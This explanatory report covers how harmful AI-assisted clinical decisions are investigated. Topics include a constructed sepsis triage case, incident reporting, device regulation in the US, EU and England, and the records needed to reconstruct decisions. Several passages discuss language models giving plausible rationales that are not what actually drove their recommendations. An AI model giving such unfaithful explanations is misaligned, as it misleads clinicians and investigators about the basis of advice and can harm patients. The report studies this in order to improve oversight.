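# Investigating harmful clinical decisions made with AI

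## What an investigation has to establish

An AI-assisted decision is a clinical decision in which a clinician or an automated process used the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The output can be a risk score, a marked area on a scan, a paragraph of advice or a drafted note. When a patient is harmed after such a decision, investigators have to find out what the system contributed. Hospitals have long investigated the role of people and equipment in harm, but AI systems add two difficulties. Many compute their results in ways that nobody, including their designers, can follow by inspection. Some also give reasons for a result, and those reasons may sound plausible even if they played no part in producing it.

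### The kinds of system

Predictive models turn patient data into a score or a class, such as a low or high risk of sepsis, and health services have used them for decades. In the United States, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI built into their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a survey brief from the federal office for health information technology. Some models also recommend treatment. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that takes 48 items from a patient's record and recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour window. Such a system relies only on the record, and Habli and colleagues point out that it could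 recommend more fluids when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

Image-reading software looks for disease on X-rays, CT scans or photographs of the skin. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counts 1,039 imaging tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI devices, nearly 80% of the total. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), AI already helps to spot strokes and skin cancers, according to the government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

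Language models are trained on text and produce text, including advice, notes and reasons. They are a type of generative AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey in which 31.5% of 2,174 US acute-care hospitals had generative AI inside their record system in 2024. Another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, so the current share is probably much higher.

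An ambient scribe captures the conversation in a consultation, transcribes it, and generates a note, letter or summary, according to *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's statutory investigator of patient-safety incidents. The scribe recommends no treatment, but if it leaves a symptom out of the note, the next clinician to read the note will miss it, and so will any other AI system that takes the record as input. HSSIB opened an investigation into these tools in the summer of 2026, as HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported, and expects to publish in summer 2027.

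In all of these uses, a clinician normally decides whether to act on the output, but a few systems work without a clinician approving each result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result that no clinician has to confirm by reading the images. If it misses a case, investigators have no individual judgement to review at the point of diagnosis, so they have to look at the people who decided where to use the system, on which patients, and with what checks.

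### A sepsis case

The running example is a constructed case. Its first half comes from *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026), which based the case's failures on documented limitations of real sepsis models.

A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with malaise, lethargy and mild confusion. Her borderline vital signs do not reach the thresholds at which staff would ordinarily escalate her care. A triage system trained on past electronic records rates her at low risk of deteriorating from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Staff put off senior review and see patients with higher scores first. Several hours later she develops septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure. Habli and colleagues report that more than 40% of patients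 with septic shock die in hospital.

The review afterwards finds that she had long been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The drug had suppressed the fast pulse that often accompanies sepsis, and the model weights pulse heavily. The clinicians cannot determine why the system gave her confusion little weight or how much any single item counted. The vendor cites proprietary constraints and declines to disclose the model's architecture or weighting. Ibrahim and Hudson use the story to argue that such opacity can prevent clinicians from giving a harmed patient a meaningful explanation.

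The second half of the case is invented and does not appear in their paper. The hospital also runs a language model that reads the risk score and the patient's record, then writes a recommendation for the triage nurse. For this patient, it recommends low priority. Its rationale (the reasons a language model gives for its output) includes the words "normal heart rate". The chart does show a normal pulse.

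In the original vignette, Ibrahim and Hudson stipulate that the model weights heart rate heavily. The hospital's investigators cannot know this because they have no access to the model. For them, the beta-blocker is a good hypothesis for explaining the score, but someone still has to test it.

### What came out, and what produced it

Any inquiry into the case has to answer five questions: what the system output, what produced that output, how the output affected the decision, whether the patient would have been harmed anyway, and who could have prevented the harm.

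The investigators need to establish which score and text the nurse had in front of her at the time. This may be clerical work when the only output is a single printed score, but here there are two outputs, one feeding the other. The score may have changed as new measurements arrived, and the language model may word its advice differently if someone asks it again.

Research on explaining AI systems distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation convinces a competent reader, while a faithful one correctly reports what produced the output. Suppose a language model advises against ibuprofen for an elderly man and gives his poor kidney function as the reason. Any doctor would accept that reason. Someone then deletes the kidney results from the record and runs the model again, and the advice stays the same. When they restore the results and instead delete a line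 noting that a previous doctor had avoided ibuprofen, the advice reverses. The kidney explanation was plausible and medically correct, but it was unfaithful because the advice depended on the line about the previous doctor.

Conversely, an explanation can describe exactly what the software did but make no clinical sense. An example might be "The score fell because the blood sample arrived at night."

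A doctor deciding about ibuprofen can check the kidney argument on its merits and act on it, whatever went on inside the model. An investigator also has to find out what caused the recommendation, because the remedy depends on it. In the sepsis case, the language model may have responded to the normal pulse, as its rationale stated. It may instead have followed the low risk score and then supplied reasons that fitted, or responded to something else in the record, such as a reassuring phrase in the triage note. The text on the screen would be the same in each case. If the pulse drove the recommendation, a warning about beta-blockers might have changed it. If the score did, giving the language model that warning might achieve nothing, and the nurse who took the score and the recommendation for two opinions had only one. The stated reason may not be the real one, since experiments have found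 language models giving reasons that did not drive their answers.

Ibrahim and Hudson propose that a meaningful explanation should contain the main clinical features that drove the output, the logic of the inference in medical terms, and the system's known reliability for patients of that kind. The language model's rationale contains the medical logic and appears to contain the features. Clinical experts cannot tell from the text alone whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that the features it lists actually drove the output.

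### From the output to the harm

An output on a screen affects a patient only if it changes what someone does, so an investigation has to establish whether it did. The triage nurse may have read the recommendation and accepted it, glanced only at the score, or decided before either appeared. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, is one explanation for a clinician going along with bad advice, but agreement alone does not show it, because a clinician and a system can reach the same wrong answer separately.

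A harmful recommendation in the logs does not establish that a patient was harmed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, in which reviewers found actively harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, though the clinicians might have written the same thing unprompted. In 118 encounters, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Correct recommendations can also cause harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of accurate recommendations that overwhelm a referral service because they are issued at too low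 a threshold.

To establish whether the patient would have been harmed anyway, an investigation has to answer two questions. The first is whether staff would have called a senior doctor sooner without the software. Her vital signs had not reached the conventional thresholds, so quite possibly she would have waited just as long. The evidence includes how full the department was that evening and how staff handled similar patients. The second question is medical: if a senior doctor had seen her promptly, would treatment have started early enough to prevent the shock? Lawyers call the combined test but-for causation, meaning whether the harm would have happened without the fault. Showing that the model had a flaw, even a glaring one, does not settle either question.

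To help identify who could have prevented the harm, investigators can use Sebin and Karaman Sebin's five stages: a vulnerability upstream, the AI system's behaviour, the way people and workflow handle its output, the resulting decision, and the injury. They note that real events may branch or skip stages. In the sepsis case, the vulnerability might be training data that taught the model too little about patients on beta-blockers. The low-risk rating follows, then the staff's acceptance of it, the deferred review and the septic shock. The developer, the hospital that bought and tested the system, and the staff on duty each had a chance to interrupt this sequence. HSSIB similarly argues in *Building a safer future for patients* that nobody can understand these risks by examining algorithms in isolation.

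Philosophers commonly hold a person responsible for a decision only if the person had control over it and understood it well enough. Habli and colleagues apply this to clinicians who use AI advice. A clinician can choose whether to follow a recommendation, but cannot alter how the system reaches it and often cannot see how. They conclude that moral accountability should extend to developers and safety engineers, though they concede that none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions either. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Any legal liability therefore has to fall on a person or an organisation.

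### Four proceedings

Several bodies may ask these questions about the same patient, for different ends. The table gives the position in England.

| Proceeding | Purpose | Standard of proof | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation (HSSIB) | Identify risks to patients and reduce them | None laid down for its findings | Entry to non-domestic premises, seizure of documents and equipment, answers to questions |
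| Professional discipline (for doctors, the General Medical Council and its tribunals) | Decide whether a practitioner is fit to practise | Balance of probabilities for disputed facts | Relevant documents and information from others, including the employer |
| Regulatory action (the Care Quality Commission for providers, the medicines and devices agency for products) | Protect the public from unsafe services and products | Beyond reasonable doubt in a prosecution; lower for most other measures | Inspection, records and product information; changes to a service or withdrawal of a product |
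| Compensation claim (civil courts) | Decide whether someone must pay for the harm | Balance of probabilities | Disclosure of documents by the parties and, more narrowly, by outsiders |

"Balance of probabilities" means more likely than not. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the low-risk rating changed the woman's outcome, a safety investigator could reasonably recommend a fix, but a claimant who had to prove that the rating caused her shock would lose. American civil courts apply the same standard, which they call "preponderance of the evidence", while state medical boards vary and some require stronger proof. The United States has no federal counterpart to HSSIB that can seize equipment after an incident in one hospital, and hospitals mostly review such events themselves. In the European Union, national bodies run professional discipline and national courts hear claims, but the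 rules on devices and AI come largely from EU law.

Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, an HSSIB investigator may require any person, including the silent vendor, to hand over information or documents necessary for an investigation. Failing to comply without reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by a fine. The Act lists a risk to a patient's safety, self-incrimination and legal professional privilege as grounds for refusal, but not commercial confidentiality. However, the power to enter premises and seize items applies only in England, which would matter if the vendor kept its model abroad.

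HSSIB keeps most of what it learns this way confidential. The Act bars its investigations from determining blame or liability, makes it an offence to disclose protected material knowingly or recklessly, and keeps its reports out of civil, criminal, employment and disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court orders otherwise. HSSIB's *How we investigate* calls this arrangement protected disclosure. The reasoning is that people speak more freely when their words cannot be used in a lawsuit. The woman in the sepsis case therefore could not ordinarily rely in court on a report from HSSIB, the body best placed to find out how the model works. She might not get a report at all, since HSSIB chooses which incidents to investigate unless a minister directs it.

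The separation between learning and enforcement nearly ended in 2026, when the government's Health Bill proposed to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and prosecutes providers. Patient-safety managers objected that staff would be less willing to share information with an investigator that was part of a regulator. In October, Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that ministers had dropped the plan, and the fact sheet for the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) now provides for HSSIB to keep its current legal status. The bill would also give the Commission five years instead of three to bring proceedings against a provider, according to Pulse Today's *CQC to be given new powers and more time to initiate proceedings*.

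## How harm involving AI is noticed and reported

In the sepsis case, the hospital's investigators knew that the nurse's screen had shown a risk score and a written recommendation. Investigators often know less at the start. An inquiry normally begins with an incident report, usually a form that a nurse or doctor fills in at the end of a shift. They describe what they saw, such as a woman waiting several hours and then going into septic shock, and mention the software only if they suspect it contributed.

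### Why the software goes unmentioned

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University white paper that draws on discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators. Patients and families can see a wrong tablet or a fall, but they can't see most clinical AI. The woman in the sepsis case could complain about the wait without learning that a model had ranked her below other patients.

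Staff may not know that a tool they use includes AI. Hospitals buy record systems that already contain predictive models, and vendors add AI to existing products through updates. A nurse who sees a coloured flag beside a patient's name may not know whether a fixed rule or a trained model put it there.

Even staff who know about the AI may blame something else for the harm. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, made this point at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A score that is too low leads to a late review, which was a familiar problem in hospitals long before AI. If an ambient scribe drops a symptom, the doctor seems to have forgotten to record it. Ratwani said that his organisation's tests of scribes find several errors in every consultation. Staff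 can also miss an error altogether, and so never report it. In a simulation Ratwani described, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

The report forms also make AI's involvement harder to identify. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's AI governance programme and co-wrote the white paper, said at the same event that health systems have no standard way to detect that AI contributed to an event. Without a field for AI, staff can only mention the tool in free text, and they may not mention it at all. A later search for "AI" will miss a report that calls the tool only "the sepsis alert".

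Predictive models can also lose accuracy gradually, a problem known as performance drift. The model stays the same, but the patients, the laboratory equipment or the way staff record symptoms changes. Suppose a hospital treats 200 people with sepsis a year, and its model misses 10% of them at first and 15% two years later. That makes ten more missed patients a year, spread over many shifts and teams, and each looks like a difficult diagnosis. Someone has to compare the model's results over time to see the decline, which is hard to do with reporting forms that each describe one patient.

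### What hospitals do now

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When a reporter uses it, the usual reviewers are joined by a clinician who knows AI, a monitor from the governance team, and the two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The clinical reviewer records the severity, root cause and remedy, even if someone caught the error in time. Less serious complaints, such as a tool that fits poorly into the workday, go to a separate repository. Dashboards count problems by tool, severity and location.

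MedStar's form has a similar option, which Ratwani called "a weak solution" because the person filling it in still has to connect the problem with the AI. The white paper gives no figures for how many events Duke's flag has caught that the old form would have missed, so the flag's value is unproven.

Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable list of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, with its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. Many health systems already keep one, often with the model version. A safety team can use the list to look up which tools were running in a department at the time of an incident, whether or not staff suspected any of them. Some health systems also require a specialist to review every report that might involve AI.

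Hospitals need measurements, rather than incident report forms, to detect drift. The American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each of them. Pooling the data allows it to spot a general decline sooner than one hospital could. MedStar is working towards recurring tests of its AI tools, modelled on a scheme in which American hospitals run simulated patients through their ordering software. Neither approach is standard. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinical AI is in use, and they warn that hospitals with fewer resources will fall behind.

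### Duties to tell a regulator

An incident report can stay inside the hospital unless someone decides that the law requires external reporting. The main legal duties to report apply to medical devices, so that person has to work out whether the software counts as one. The table lists the deadlines.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting (Part 803 of the FDA's regulations) | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
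| US device reporting | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |
| Device vigilance in the EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
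| EU AI Act, Article 73, as it applies to medical devices | Provider (normally the manufacturer) | Breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting periods run from the day the hospital or company becomes aware of the event. Under the American rules, a hospital must report when it has information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to the harm. It doesn't need proof, and its report is not an admission. Mistakes in using a device count, so a nurse's misreading of a score could make the event reportable. But if nobody at the hospital has connected the septic shock with the score, the hospital has no information suggesting that a device was involved, and the period of ten working days does not start.

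In England, a nurse who suspects the software can report it in two ways. The NHS's Learn from Patient Safety Events service records incidents of every kind. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes reports of problems with devices, including software that qualifies as one, through its Yellow Card scheme, which patients can also use. Yellow Card reports are voluntary for staff, but manufacturers have a legal duty to report under surveillance regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. If the nurse records a delay in treating sepsis but does not also submit a Yellow Card report, the MHRA may hear nothing about the software.

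The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers incidents that lead to harm indirectly, which matters for software because it nearly always injures patients through someone else's decision. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents. This is the closest these rules come to requiring manufacturers to report drift, but it depends on them receiving enough reports to see a trend.

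After a report, the manufacturer does most of the investigating, since it holds the design files and the software. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to sort true alerts from false ones, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check whether its conclusions are right.

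The FDA can question a manufacturer, inspect it or press for a recall, but it has fewer people to do so than before. FDA insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A digital health policy unit lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. A health department spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting in the field and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

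### What the AI Act adds for medical devices

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk, because the Act gives that status to devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The final deal on the 2026 amendments kept devices under the Act's direct high-risk rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, although the European Parliament had proposed moving them out during the negotiations.

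For devices, however, *Article 73*(10) limits reporting to one type of serious incident, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths are reported only through device vigilance. If the sepsis case had happened in France, the effect of the beta-blocker would have been a matter for the device authority. If the manufacturer then found that its model also gave falsely low scores to patients of one ethnic group, that could be unlawful discrimination, and the company might have to file a second report under the AI Act. Joyce and colleagues cite analyses in which sepsis and risk-scoring models trained on skewed data underestimated risk in patients who were not white.

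Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 therefore appears to be in force without any high-risk medical devices to apply to before those dates. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

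The Omnibus also changed the rules so that incident reports go to the EU's AI Office for some systems made by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. The change excludes AI in medical devices, so reports about a diagnostic device would still go to a national authority.

Hospitals that use an AI system are deployers under the Act, and will have to inform the system's provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Until the authorities know of the incident, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice opened a consultation on the draft and offered a reporting template.

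### Decision support outside the US device rules

In the United States, a good deal of clinical software is not a medical device at all. Congress created an exemption in 2016 for some decision-support software, on the reasoning that a clinician who can check a recommendation does not have to rely on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

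- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory test, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for instance symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

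Image-reading software fails the first condition, so it remains a device. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

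On that reasoning, both systems in the sepsis case would count as devices in the United States, since the nurse used them to decide who needed urgent attention. But the guidance describes the FDA's approach and is not binding, and developers of sepsis models may not all have sought clearance. Joyce and colleagues say policymakers still need to clarify, among other things, how tools that hospitals build themselves are treated compared with commercial ones.

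The 2026 guidance left more software outside FDA oversight. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. The FDA now will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), commenting on an earlier January version, said that the change would let more products reach the market without prior FDA review. If the software is not a device, neither the hospital nor the developer has to file a device report after an injury. Many documentation tools also fall outside the FDA's authority, according to Joyce and colleagues, so an ambient scribe's omission may never be reported to a federal regulator.

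The fourth condition does not fit language models well. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, a statement of the inputs, and information about the individual patient. It also says that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they see how the logic was applied to that patient. A language model's rationale appears to show this, but it may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. In the ibuprofen example, a doctor who checked the kidney results would have reviewed a basis for the advice without seeing what had actually produced it.

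A developer could reply that this does no harm, since the statute protects the clinician's own judgement and the doctor can still weigh the kidney argument on its merits. That reply holds when the stated reason is true and sufficient. It is weaker when the real reason is one the doctor would have rejected, such as reliance on an out-of-date note, and the rationale leaves it out. The doctor then has no prompt to look for it, and a fluent medical argument may discourage looking.

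The exemption does little to screen out software that gives unfaithful rationales, because it depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA's recommendations cover the information given to users in the product and its labelling, but they don't include a test of whether each rationale is faithful. A developer could therefore supply all the recommended information in good faith and still sell a product whose users cannot review the real basis of its advice.

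### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. According to Reuters, it has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The FDA has not confirmed any of these reports. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One describes fluid from around the brain leaking from a patient's nose, and another describes a surgeon puncturing the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after a major artery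 was injured.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022, and her suit says that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give the brain room to swell. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her suit alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and wanted AI in the product partly as a marketing tool. It also claims that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. He was a consultant to Acclarent at the time, with at least $135,000 in fees related to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material from the public.

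Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it only distributed the system. The suits were still pending when Reuters reported on them in February 2026. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the injuries.

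The company is right about what the reports can show, although it has an interest in saying so. The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four. To work out the risk per operation, an investigator would need to know how many operations used the system in each period. If, to use invented figures, surgeons used it 1,000 times a year before the change and 10,000 times a year afterwards, the number of reports per operation would have fallen slightly. Reporting habits may also have changed, since publicity and lawsuits prompt people to report. The FDA warns that it sometimes gets several reports about one incident and that reports often lack detail. Surgeons can also injure an artery in sinus surgery without any navigation system.

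An investigator would also need to establish which part of the product failed. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports allege a wrong instrument position, so the investigator would have to find out whether the new component helped locate the instruments or whether another part of the system did that. If the AI had no role in it, the rise in reports could reflect a real fault unrelated to AI. The product may still be at fault, and a jump of this size is a good reason to obtain the software, the logs and the number of operations, which the reports do not contain.

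### What the wider figures show

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. In one, the reporter wrote that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures wrongly, but did not claim that a patient was harmed. Its owner, Samsung Medison, says that the report indicates no safety issue. The true share of reports involving AI problems could be higher than 8%, because a reporter may describe a wrong reading without mentioning the algorithm behind it, or lower, because a software fault may be in a menu or a network connection.

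Handley, Krevat, Ratwani and colleagues (2024) read 429 FDA reports one by one for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged 108 of them, about a quarter, to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell, which makes it harder for an investigator to find earlier cases like the one at hand.

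Recalls are firmer evidence because each one reflects a decision that a product needed correcting or removing. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. The total includes recalls for any fault in a product that contains AI, whether or not the AI caused it. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182, and delay or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which seem unlikely to have come from an algorithm.

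Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route, called 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one and does not require a prospective test on patients. After adjusting for the type of company, clinical specialty and period of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The odds were 5.9 times as high for products from publicly traded companies. This kind of association does not show that the missing tests caused the recalls. Large companies may sell more widely used devices, whose faults are noticed sooner. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but did not say which it doubted.

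*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI device recalls, found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls. But manufacturers can also fix faults through updates, and Lee and colleagues excluded updates that were not labeled as recalls. Their figures would therefore omit a model that missed patients for months and then improved with a routine release.

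## The records needed to reconstruct the decision

A software update that fixes a fault can also remove the evidence of it. If the vendor in the sepsis case replaces its model a week after the woman collapses, the hospital can no longer run the version that rated her at low risk, and its investigators have to rely on whatever the systems saved that evening. Hospital record systems keep audit logs, which list who opened or changed each part of a record and when. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that those logs do not capture the use of AI models, and that medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use. The evidence therefore depends on what the hospital and the vendor decided to save before the injury.

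### What to save

The table lists the records an investigation needs and applies each one to the sepsis case.

| Record | What it establishes | What investigators could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as the system received them, with the time of each measurement | The information behind the output | Did the model have the pulse, the confusion and the beta-blocker when it computed the score? |
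| Model and software version | Which system to examine | Is the model now under test the one that rated her? |
| Thresholds and alert rules | How a score became a category or an alert | Did she fall just below the cut-off for urgent review, or far below it? |
| Full prompt and retrieved documents | The instructions and text that the language model worked from | Which risk score did it receive, and did a reassuring triage note come with it? |
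| Sampling settings | How much the text could vary between runs | Was "low priority" the model's usual answer or a rare one? |
| Raw output | What the software produced before anything altered it | Did the language model write a warning that the display cut off? |
| The screen as it appeared to staff | What reached the clinician | Did the nurse have the rationale in front of her, or only a coloured flag? |
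| Times at which staff viewed, accepted, edited or overrode the output | Whether the output could have affected the decision | Did she assign the priority before or after the recommendation appeared? |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medico-legal problems, gives a similar list and adds that the logs need synchronised clocks. If the triage server's clock runs five minutes slow, a recommendation that appeared just after the nurse's decision can look as if it came first.

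The patient's chart cannot reliably replace the saved inputs, because staff keep correcting and adding to it. Suppose the woman's medication list was empty when she arrived and a pharmacist entered the beta-blocker the next morning. A chart printed a month later includes the drug, so investigators might conclude that the model had the information and gave it too little weight. Because the model never received it, retraining would not help, and the hospital would instead need to get medication lists into the system sooner.

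Test results have a similar problem, since a nurse draws a blood sample some time before the result reaches the record. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding hospital stays day by day in order to test AI systems on them. When the timing of an item is uncertain, the method releases it on the latest day it could plausibly have become known, so that errors withhold information instead of revealing it too early. That rule is sensible for a test, but in an investigation it would tend to excuse the staff, some of whom may have known earlier. Investigators should therefore work out both the earliest and the latest plausible time.

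The age of a measurement can matter as much as its value. Noori and colleagues logged every prediction made for 212 intensive-care admissions in Bern by BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. One of the measurements was lactate, which builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors were not worried. Earlier tests of the model had found only a minor effect because they excluded time points with missing measurements. An investigator who had a log of lactate values but not their ages could easily mistake the falling score for a sign of recovery.

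Alert rules need to be saved separately from the model because they can change while the model stays the same. BEACON raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, then sends no more alarms for a period that lengthens if the patient remains at high risk. In the logs, 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the hospital stopped sending them those alarms. The same score might therefore have alerted a doctor before the change but not after it.

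If the software can place orders itself, investigators also need the reply from the system meant to carry them out. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested language models that order tests and medicines in a simulated record system. Some orders went to an address that the real record server rejects, yet the simulation told the model they had succeeded. In a hospital, a log kept only on the model's side could show an order as placed when the record system had rejected it.

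*The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from British and Irish colorectal surgeons, recommends that clinical records explicitly state the role and extent of AI in decisions and treatment. Investigators who read such an entry will know to look for the software's log. They still need the log because a clinician writing at the end of a shift may not remember the software's exact wording or score.

### Why replay can fail

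Replay means running the same version of a system again on the inputs it had at the time. Investigators can use it to search for causes, but they first have to show that it reproduces the original result. This is fairly easy with many predictive models, because the same model file gives the same score for the same inputs. The difficulty is usually obtaining the original file and inputs.

A vendor that hosts its own model can update it without changing the product's name, so the log needs an exact version identifier. The vendor can also retire the model, and a hospital that used it over the internet will then have no copy to run. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor to preserve the model as soon as anyone suspects that it was involved, even if the inquiry will start months later.

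Data feeds change too. The hospital in Bern moved to a new data management system in 2024, and BEACON's developers had to match the stored items to the model's inputs again. BEACON's circulation model turns 25 clinical variables into almost 600 features, such as trends over time, so investigators who saved the variables would still need the version of the code that calculated the features.

Language models add a further difficulty because the same model can produce different text from the same prompt. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. The software divides each score by T, so a token's probability is proportional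 to exp(score/T). Suppose the only candidates are "low", with a score of 2, and "high", with a score of 1. The software picks "low" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and 62% of the time at 2.

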